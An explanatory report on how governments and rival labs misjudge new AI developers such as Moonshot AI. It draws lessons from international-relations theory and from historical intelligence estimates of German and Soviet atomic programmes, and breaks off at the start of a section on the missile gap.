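# How governments and rivals misjudge new AI developers, and how inspection and testing can help

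## What do outsiders try to judge about a new AI developer, and what can they see?

An AI developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains its own advanced AI models. When a new one appears, governments and rival labs have to judge what it wants, how far it will go and what it can do, usually with little evidence. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to...* opens with an example from July 2026. Observers had just declared that Chinese labs had too little computing power to reach the frontier when Kimi K3 appeared, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI that came close to the best American ones. The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date. Computing power, or compute, is the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time.

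### Intentions, resolve and capability

Those observers were judging capability, which is what a developer's models can do. Intentions and resolve are separate matters. Intentions are what the developer, or the state behind it, means to do with the models. Resolve is how much loss and risk an actor will accept to reach its goal.

Rivals of a hypothetical lab might believe that it wants to sell coding software, that it will abandon its largest model if investors lose patience, and that its best model trails the leaders by a year. If the model actually trails by two months, the rivals have badly misjudged the lab's capability, but they may still be right about what it wants and when it would give up. If the one-year estimate is correct but the lab is really building for its country's army, the estimate would not alert rivals to the military purpose.

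In practice people substitute one judgement for another, as when they take a strong Chinese model as proof of a Chinese plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) avoids this inference. It finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That finding could be wrong, but a higher test score for the next Chinese model would not show that it was.

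### How developers make a model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Staff first gather and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the developer runs the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and takes less compute but a great deal of labour. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and releases it, or keeps it for its own staff. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

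Developers that are behind can catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push past the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. But an outsider cannot tell from a good answer alone whether the lab developed the model's ability independently or distilled it from another model.

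Developers release models in two main forms. Customers of a closed model send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run and test it themselves. Most comparisons between models rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

The same experts note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. But outsiders can look for evidence in chip sales, data centres' power use, researchers' job changes and the customers of finished models.

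### The evidence in view

A released model is the best evidence of capability that most outsiders will get, because they can test it with their own questions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be relatively easy to gauge deployed systems this way, and developers are likely to deploy powerful systems widely because the economic benefits would be so large. That expectation is reasonable for a start-up that depends on sales, but less so for a lab whose backers value secrecy over revenue. Either developer may also have a newer model that it has not released.

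Test scores also tend to overstate how well models work in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks are outdated or cover a narrow set of tasks, and sometimes the questions were in a model's training data. Models are also better at some tasks than others. According to AFP's *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026), the ranking platform Arena placed Kimi K3 first for coding and ninth for text queries, so observers could form quite different impressions depending on which ranking they saw. At that point, nobody outside Moonshot could run the model independently. The company had promised to release the weights on 27 July, eleven days after Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared.

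When a developer gives away its model's weights, outsiders make different guesses about why. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, attributed Beijing's tolerance of such releases mostly to strategic blindness about AI's dangers, and the rest to a shortage of compute for serving customers and a lack of buyers for Chinese models below the frontier. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a commercial explanation, that a lab without the hardware to serve every user can still spread its influence by letting others run its model. The accounts differ partly because Ball was explaining a government's choice and Chan a company's. Ball also works for a competitor, as The Decoder pointed out.

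Outsiders use research papers to judge a developer's capability and safety papers to judge its intentions, but the developer chooses what goes into both. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources might reveal loss of control over AI, advises treating a company's safety evaluations with the same suspicion as any interested party's account of itself. A lab that publishes little may still know a good deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has described how know-how might reach labs with little compute as researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. Once one lab has shown that something works, others may work hard to repeat it.

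Prices are hard to interpret. A low price may mean that a lab runs its model efficiently, which is evidence about its capability, or that the lab and its backers will take losses to win customers, which is evidence about their resolve. Fortune (2026) gave several reasons for low Chinese prices, including cheaper power, efficiency forced on labs by export controls that left them with weaker chips, and a willingness to accept lower margins for market share. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens for each task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

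A lab's hiring gives clues to its future capability, and the kinds of specialist it seeks give clues to its plans. The usual mistake is to generalise from famous names, such as Moonshot's chief executive, who returned to China from America. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, questions whether such returnees are giving China an advantage. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at US labs. Qian also points to small workforces, but this is less convincing because Moonshot built Kimi K3 with about 300 employees.

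Outsiders can try to count chips and data centres as they would missiles, though Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is not easy to count. Chips are an input, so they are only indirect evidence of a developer's capability. They are better evidence of its resolve, because a lab that buys many of them has accepted a large expense. A tally of purchases can also miss much of the compute in use. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, observed that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, and Semafor relayed a report that Moonshot had combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing Kimi K3. If so, an analyst who counted only the chips Moonshot owned would have underestimated its compute.

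National totals can push the estimate the other way. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people cite as a sign that it will win. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and that more electricity can't make up for missing chips. Even a single data centre's power bill doesn't show how much of the building is used to train new models and how much to serve customers. Qian also rejects the claim that surveillance gives China a lead in training data, since Chinese and American labs largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian argues that fear of China has become an excuse for not slowing American AI down, so the essay's figures need the same scrutiny as the ones Qian disputes. Still, it is useful to check any estimate against Qian's central complaint that observers mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for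 useful capabilities and single examples for the whole landscape.

Public statements are the main open evidence of intentions and resolve, but they are easy to make. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the leading AI chips, said that China was "right behind us". Epoch AI examined the hardware and concluded that China was not about to leap ahead, since its top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia. One practitioner in *Signals in the Noise* suspected that dramatic stories about AI, including boasts and accounts of systems "going rogue", may serve investor relations as much as they reflect what happened. Statements that go against a developer's own interest deserve more weight. Moonshot's admission that Kimi K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" was more useful to outsiders than its claim of frontier-level performance.

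That leaves leaks and secret intelligence, which can inform all three judgements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists human sources that could reveal how capable a hidden project is: spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single programme to build AI that matches people across most mental work, adds methods that need no inside source, such as checking grid data for data centres' energy use, tracking chip smuggling and keeping lists of key researchers. These methods mostly reveal resources. Only someone inside is likely to know what the leadership would do if the money ran short, and that person may have a grudge, a partial view or a reason to exaggerate.

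### Why a new developer is harder to judge

Rivals can check an established lab's claims against its record. If the lab has announced three models and each turned out slightly worse than promised, rivals know how much to discount its claims about the fourth. A new lab has only one or two releases, too few to tell steady progress from luck.

Unreleased models make a new developer harder to judge. Outsiders have some sense of how long an older lab usually holds back a finished model, but they do not know whether a newcomer's public model is its best or one it has already surpassed.

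Outsiders often have to judge a new lab's government as well as the lab, and a government's published plan is poor evidence of what a company intends. Even Ball, a former government adviser, was surprised that Beijing permits open releases at all, which suggests how little outsiders can assume about the relationship between a lab and its government. The lab itself may not know what its government will later ask of it.

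### The cost of guessing too high or too low

Overestimating a newcomer can set off an unnecessary race. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that several scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven its less-than-cautious pace. It also cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes rivals less willing to share it. Rendall and colleagues add that the error can be self-fulfilling, since China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race spreads. In the worst case, a state attacks to stop a rival from pulling ahead, though they doubt that either nuclear-armed power would go to war over activity that looked harmless.

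Governments may also respond to an inflated estimate by imposing restrictions. After the success of DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, several analysts argued for tighter export controls rather than faster American development. If the threat is smaller than it looked, such controls reduce sales and goodwill for little gain in safety.

Outsiders who underestimate a developer are caught by surprise and prepare their defences too late. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Kimi K3 surprised the US technology industry. For companies, that mostly means losing customers, but governments have more at stake. If a government expects a year to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks and gets two months, hospitals and power companies will face the attacks with old software. An open-weight release makes the problem worse because the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Outsiders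 can also easily underrate a developer's resolve. Moonshot built its own software system, Mooncake, because it lacked chips, so some who expected the shortage to hold the company back may have misjudged its persistence as much as its skill.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early risk adopting useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof leave society exposed. Better evidence would help them avoid both errors. To gather some of this evidence by testing models themselves, the US government set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI also houses the report's secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The two bodies' tests provide direct evidence of what a model can do, but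 much less evidence of what its developer wants or how much the developer would give up to get it.

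## Why do observers misread the intentions of rising powers?

International relations scholars have studied the same problem in states for more than half a century. A rising power is a state whose wealth and military strength are growing quickly relative to others', and its neighbours want to know how it will use that strength. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) defined a state's intentions as the ways it thinks it will act in a wide range of future situations. He added that leaders often don't know how they would act, so there may be no plan for an outsider to discover.

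The political scientist Robert Jervis drew on psychology and diplomatic history. "Hypotheses on Misperception" (1968) sets out his fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread each other. He expanded on them in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which became the standard book on the subject.

### Fitting evidence to beliefs

The first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, more so when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of the theory. Jervis cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people normal playing cards mixed with some whose colours were reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the reversed cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had identified one, they spotted others much faster.

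Jervis did not regard it as irrational to keep a view despite some contrary evidence. An astronomer who rebuilt his theory after every odd reading would make no progress. But in 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved, dismissed this as unreasonable and crossed out his first observation, so he missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis's second hypothesis is that people err more often by holding on to a view for too long than by dropping it too soon.

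Being right is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but according to Jervis both men interpreted each new German action to fit what they already believed. At the time of a decision, the evidence for the mistaken view may be as good as the evidence for the correct one. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, also emphasised how hard it is to identify a misperception and to show that it helped cause a war.

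Decision-makers' prior beliefs come partly from their careers and countries, and partly from recent history. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought the German chancellor, Bismarck, was planning more aggression, although his main goal was to protect the status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war. After Hitler, Western leaders became quicker to see other leaders as aggressors who had to be met by force, although Hitler's career had not made such aggressors more common.

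Jervis also proposed that people keep their existing beliefs more easily when contradictory information arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each small piece. If he is right, rivals with a low opinion of a lab could keep that opinion while the lab improves through a dozen modest releases, but the same improvement in a single release would force them to reconsider.

Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook how well their evidence fits other theories. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway and expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted a breakout and an invasion of Norway equally well, and the invasion took both countries by surprise.

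### A worked example: secrecy

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a fact such as a lab's secrecy should count. As an example with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks 20% of new AI labs have hostile aims and the other 80% are purely commercial. Suppose also that 90% of hostile labs are secretive, but so are 60% of commercial ones, because they have trade secrets to protect.

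Out of 100 new labs, 20 are hostile and 18 of those are secretive. Another 80 are commercial and 48 of those are secretive. That makes 66 secretive labs, of which 18 are hostile:

P(hostile | secretive) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Learning that a lab is secretive should raise the observer's estimate that it is hostile from 20% to only about 27%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between two rates, and secrecy is only one and a half times as common among hostile labs (90%) as among other labs (60%). A careless observer notices that nearly all hostile labs are secretive and wrongly concludes that a secretive lab is nearly certain to be hostile.

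The observer would learn more from whether a lab is open. Only 2 of the 20 hostile labs are open, compared with 32 of the 80 commercial ones, so the chance that an open lab is hostile is 2 in 34, or about 6%. This estimate holds only until hostile labs learn to imitate openness.

The example also shows how observers become overconfident. An observer might notice that a lab conceals its chips, investors and staff size, and count these as three independent pieces of evidence, which would raise the estimate to about 46%. If a single policy of secrecy explains all three, the correct estimate is still 27%. Jervis warned more generally that many events give less independent support to a belief than its holder realises.

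An observer's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate. Someone who began at 60% would end at about 69% after seeing the same secrecy. The two observers would still disagree about the lab, even though both had reasoned correctly.

Jervis suggested that decision-makers should decide in advance which evidence would count for and against their theories, so that they recognize when events don't fit them. He also wanted governments to employ people to argue for unpopular hypotheses, preferably people who believed them. In 1962 several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this and conclude that the ships carried missiles.

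### Hostility, unity and the security dilemma

Jervis hypothesized several biases, including a tendency for decision-makers to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials consider suspicion part of their job, and others think it safer to assume the worst. He based this hypothesis on his impression that history contains more false alarms than missed threats, but he offered no count. He also pointed out that a government may reasonably accept more false alarms if wrongly trusting an aggressor would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

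Governments also tend to see others' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own policies but see only the results of other governments' decisions. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had mostly talked to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in his government that favoured doing so. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute there, and each government assumed the other's agents were following official policy.

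People misjudge their own influence in two ways. When another state does what they want, they tend to take the credit, as American representatives in Russia did when they protested and the Bolsheviks then changed course. When it does something unwelcome, they blame its motives and overlook their part in provoking it. Suppose a Chinese lab postponed a release because of a software fault, shortly after American officials had complained, and later began designing its own chips because the United States had restricted exports. The officials might credit their complaint for the delay and blame Chinese ambition for the chips.

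This blindness makes the security dilemma worse. The dilemma arises because no authority stands above states to protect them, a condition scholars call anarchy. When one state arms to make itself safer, its neighbour becomes less safe, even if the first state has no wish to attack. The neighbour then arms too. The historian Herbert Butterfield, whom Jervis quoted, explained that each side knows it means no harm, so it can't understand why the other is nervous, and it forgets that the other cannot see inside its mind.

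In the 1960s, "spiral" theorists thought Western threats were frightening a basically defensive Soviet Union, while supporters of deterrence thought weakness would encourage an aggressive one. Jervis argued that the two camps shared a general view of international politics but disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. He criticised the spiral theorists for offering little or no evidence for their view of Soviet intentions, and he did not conclude that governments should always reassure their rivals. Threatening a frightened rival makes matters worse, as does making concessions to a greedy one, so a government that misjudges its rival's intentions is likely to choose the wrong policy.

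### Why rational observers also get it wrong

Rising powers are hard to read partly because they know others are watching. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action, such as a diplomatic note, that gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest person. An index is evidence that observers believe is hard to fake because it is tied to the actor's real capability or intentions. That belief can be wrong, and an actor that discovers which indices its rivals trust has a reason to manipulate them.

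In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed how such incentives can leave even unbiased leaders misinformed. He started from the fact that war is costly, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, and asked what stops them.

Suppose two states are disputing territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A has a 60% chance of winning all of it. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose A owes its 60% chance to secret improvements in its army, and B still puts that chance at 30%. B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will concede no more than 40, while A will accept no less than 50. A split that gives A between 50 and 70 would still leave both better off than war, but B won't offer one because it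 underestimates A.

A could tell B how strong its army is, but a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal, so B has good reason to doubt it. Proving the claim might mean revealing the weapons or plans that give A its advantage. Fearon described this problem as private information about capability or resolve, combined with incentives to misrepresent it. In his account, the danger would remain even if both leaders reasoned perfectly. A state can also have an incentive to bluff about weapons it does not have, as the case of Iraq before 2003 suggests.

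Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which states can see a good bargain but one of them would later have reason to break it. He thought that the security dilemma explained too little without one of these mechanisms. If an arms build-up leads to a war that nobody wanted, someone must have miscalculated, and a full explanation must also show why diplomacy did not correct the mistake. Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ends in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the more serious.

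Fearon's argument implies that a wrong estimate alone does not prove that an observer was biased, because the other side may have had good reasons to hide the truth. The argument does not show that bias is rare, however.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examined which evidence governments used to judge their adversaries' intentions. She studied American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter (1977–80) and in President Reagan's second term (1985–88), and British assessments of Nazi Germany (1934–39). She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case she checked whether estimates of intentions changed when a given kind of evidence changed, and whether officials cited that evidence as their reason.

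Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations. The capabilities thesis is that observers infer intentions from an adversary's armed forces, especially from large increases or cuts. The behaviour thesis is that they look at other actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country or joining a binding treaty. Her own "selective attention" thesis is that leaders favour evidence that is vivid or fits their expectations, above all their impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services favour the military data they are best at collecting.

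President Carter, his national security adviser and his secretary of state drew different conclusions from the same Soviet interventions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had distrusted Moscow the most from the start, and in 1978 he decided that Soviet involvement in Africa was part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting opportunities. Carter sided with neither until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, when he abruptly changed his mind. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they had reached an understanding, and he took Brezhnev's explanation for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance called the invasion an aberration and kept his earlier view.

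Reagan changed his mind in the opposite direction. After four summits, he was describing the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, as almost a friend. By the spring of 1988, when Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, were convinced that Soviet aims had changed. Reagan was also impressed by gestures that required little sacrifice, such as exit permits for people whose names he had given to Gorbachev. None of this persuaded the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and neither did a treaty in which Gorbachev accepted larger missile cuts than the Americans had to make.

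Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler misled him. In September 1938 he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by 1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe, based on Hitler's writings, German propaganda and the militarisation of German society. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia and broke a personal promise Hitler had made to him. Until then Hitler had claimed land where Germans lived, which was consistent with both limited and unlimited aims.

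American intelligence agencies in the 1970s judged Soviet aims mainly from the military balance, and the agencies that thought the Soviet Union stronger also thought it more aggressive. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which contributed to their overestimate of Soviet hostility. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan revised his. The British chiefs of staff similarly judged the risk of war from the state of German rearmament, and in April 1938 they calculated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942.

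Yarhi-Milo also found that some American reasoning was circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from those estimates. Analysts of AI could easily do the same if they assumed that a lab was part of a military programme, concluded that it therefore had secret chips, and then cited the chips as evidence of the programme.

The evidence fitted selective attention best. The capabilities thesis described the intelligence services well but the leaders poorly, and the behaviour thesis had moderate support, since costly actions changed some leaders' minds but not others'. Three cases, all of democracies watching dictatorships, are a small base for a general rule. The British evidence on intelligence is also weaker than the American, because assessing German politics was the job of the Foreign Office, not the chiefs of staff.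 Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether the judgements were correct, so her study can't establish whether meetings or missile counts are the better guide. Meetings misled Chamberlain but seem to have helped Reagan see a real change before his analysts did.

### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that great powers can never be confident of each other's intentions, because neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. He summarised the case in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against major rivals, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals would not be enough, because a state that only wants security may seek it by destroying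 its rivals. Past conduct helps only if the leaders, their aims and their circumstances stay the same, which they rarely do.

Rosato considers future intentions the hardest to judge, because a state that sincerely wants peace today may change its mind after getting a new government or new technology. In a later book, Rosato argued that even powers reputed to trust each other, such as the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War, remained mistrustful.

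Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had long argued that states can learn something about each other from costly signals, which are acts that an actor with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. In Yarhi-Milo's summary of Glaser's view, a military build-up can persuade an adversary that a state wants more than security. Arms-control agreements can reassure, especially if they limit offensive weapons and include effective checks. Rosato answers that states need a mixture of weapons and can't agree on which ones are offensive, as they found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932.

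The two sides disagree partly about how much certainty a government needs. Rosato is persuasive that no government can be sure of another's intentions, especially in the distant future. But a government deciding how much to spend on defence does not need to be sure, and would find it useful to learn that the chance of hostile aims is 5% rather than 40%. Rosato's argument does not rule out learning this. His forecast that conflict between the United States and China is virtually inevitable also depends on leaders assuming the worst when they are unsure, which Yarhi-Milo found they do not always do.

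David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) explains why doubt can encourage cooperation. Established powers often trade with a rising state and help it grow, although it may one day threaten them. Edelstein argues that this happens because some leaders focus on the near term and others on the long term. The gains from cooperation are available now, while the threat is distant and may never appear, so leaders with pressing problems put off dealing with it. The rising state expects to be stronger later, so it has reason to avoid a quarrel in the meantime.

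This is compatible with Jervis's claim that governments overrate hostility, because a government can be suspicious of a state and still see an advantage in waiting. Waiting also gives it time to learn more about the state. But a rising state with aggressive plans has as much reason as a peaceful one to behave well while it is weak, so years of good conduct may show little about what it will do once it is strong.

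### Resolve and reputation

A government may know what its rival wants but not how much the rival would risk to get it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. President Kennedy mainly wanted to know how far the Soviet Union would go, and he could not learn that by counting its missiles.

Daryl Press concluded in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge an opponent's threats mainly by whether it has the power to carry them out and enough at stake to want to, rather than by its record of standing firm or backing down. He studied the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders continued to take his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. If Press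 is right, a country that fights only to protect its reputation loses lives with little effect on whether its later threats are believed.

Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of many international disputes. They found that states that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges than states that had stood firm. They also argued that studying crises can hide the effect of reputation, because rivals may not challenge a state known for firmness, and then there is no crisis to study.

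Both findings may be true, because Press studied what leaders discussed once a crisis had begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which states got into disputes at all. Their statistical result is the better evidence on whether reputation matters over the long run, though states that back down may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. A new developer has almost no record, so observers have to judge it mostly by the factors Press emphasised, which are its capabilities and what it stands to lose.

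### From states to companies

The psychological hypotheses should be the easiest to apply to AI developers, because they concern the observer. An official who expects a threat will probably see one in an ambiguous research paper, much as earlier officials did in ambiguous troop movements. Jervis warned that findings about individuals apply to organisations only with great care, and this holds for companies as well as governments. Observers' tendency to overestimate how unified a rival is may be even stronger with AI labs, since they can mistake a founder, a company and a government for a single actor with one plan.

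Private information is also a problem with AI developers, but a company has different reasons to mislead than a state does. A start-up looking for investors gains by exaggerating what its models can do, while a company that fears export controls gains by understating it. The same lab may have both incentives at once. But customers can test a released model for themselves, whereas states don't let rivals test their armies.

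The assumption of anarchy applies least well to AI companies. Two companies in the same country can sign contracts that a court will enforce, and neither expects the other to use force. A company that falls behind can sell itself to a competitor or move into another business. Rosato's reasoning depends on states having to fear force, so it gives one commercial lab little reason to assume the worst about another. Labs can still face something like a security dilemma if each speeds up and cuts back on safety testing for fear that the other will. The security dilemma applies in full between governments that expect AI to bring military power, and no court can resolve it for them.

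Companies can also change their aims faster than most states. Within a year, a lab may replace its chief executive, run out of money, accept a military contract or get a new owner. Rosato's warning about future intentions therefore applies at least as strongly to labs. An observer who correctly understands a founder's aims still needs to know who can overrule the founder.

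## How accurate were past estimates of secret weapons programmes?

Historians can check old estimates of secret weapons programmes against what later came to light, which nobody can yet do for most judgements about AI developers. In five especially well-known cases, governments overestimated a rival three times and underestimated one twice. They were mostly trying to judge capability, but where they lacked evidence they often relied on assumptions about what the rival wanted.

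### The German atomic project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of a major American atomic laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists were as able as American ones and had drawn the same conclusions.

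He was right about their knowledge but wrong about the conclusions they drew from it. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany continued modest research into reactors.

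British intelligence had largely worked out by the end of 1943 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. It had a source inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading physicist. It also saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944, but he would not accept the conclusion as final until he had an explanation for repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

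The Allies settled the question with the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the advancing armies into German laboratories. They read captured papers, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the remaining materials and scientists.

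It was difficult for Groves to judge whether failing to find a German factory meant that there wasn't one. The failure was good evidence only if a factory would be hard to hide, and by 1944 the Americans had good reason to think it would be, since their own project had needed enormous plants. According to Jackson's summary of his book on atomic intelligence in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton counts the German case as a success for American intelligence and credits Groves's central control of it. That is fair to the later work, but the estimate that helped push the United States from research into production in 1942 was still a guess.

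### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one.

The CIA's earliest estimate, from October 1946, was vaguer but closer to the truth, giving a range of 1950 to 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the analysts then became more precise and less accurate. By December 1947 they thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful, and in July 1948 they settled on the dates they were still repeating in August 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought they never would.

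The analysts could learn little from inside the Soviet Union, so they based their estimates on its uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore there, and the United States and Britain were buying up the ore elsewhere. Soviet ore was indeed poor, often only 1–2% uranium, but the Soviets found usable deposits in the Urals.

Better evidence was available. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3–5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers later showed some of it going to a known uranium plant. The CIA's own calculations suggested that the Soviets could be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

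The analysts rejected the implication because they believed the Soviet Union had too little ore for a project that large. They treated their ore estimate as a fact and used it to dismiss the best evidence against it. In July 1949 a joint intelligence committee similarly discounted signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. The committee suggested in its estimate, held by the National Security Archive, that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

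The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project, which left out several Soviet advantages. Soviet scientists had German colleagues, a published American account of the wartime project and information from spies, and they knew that a bomb would work. In 1950 the CIA still believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviet scientists.

Steury offers several explanations for the failure, including overconfidence, scientists' unfamiliarity with reports from spies, and lack of attention. The responsible office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, also emphasises neglect, and notes that analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. By then, an American aircraft had collected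 radioactive debris from the test over the Pacific.

Estimating an AI lab's progress from its known supply of chips is much like the CIA's reasoning about uranium, and can go wrong in the same way. It is also a mistake to assume that a follower will need as long as the leader did.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Many American officials concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, a disparity they called the missile gap.

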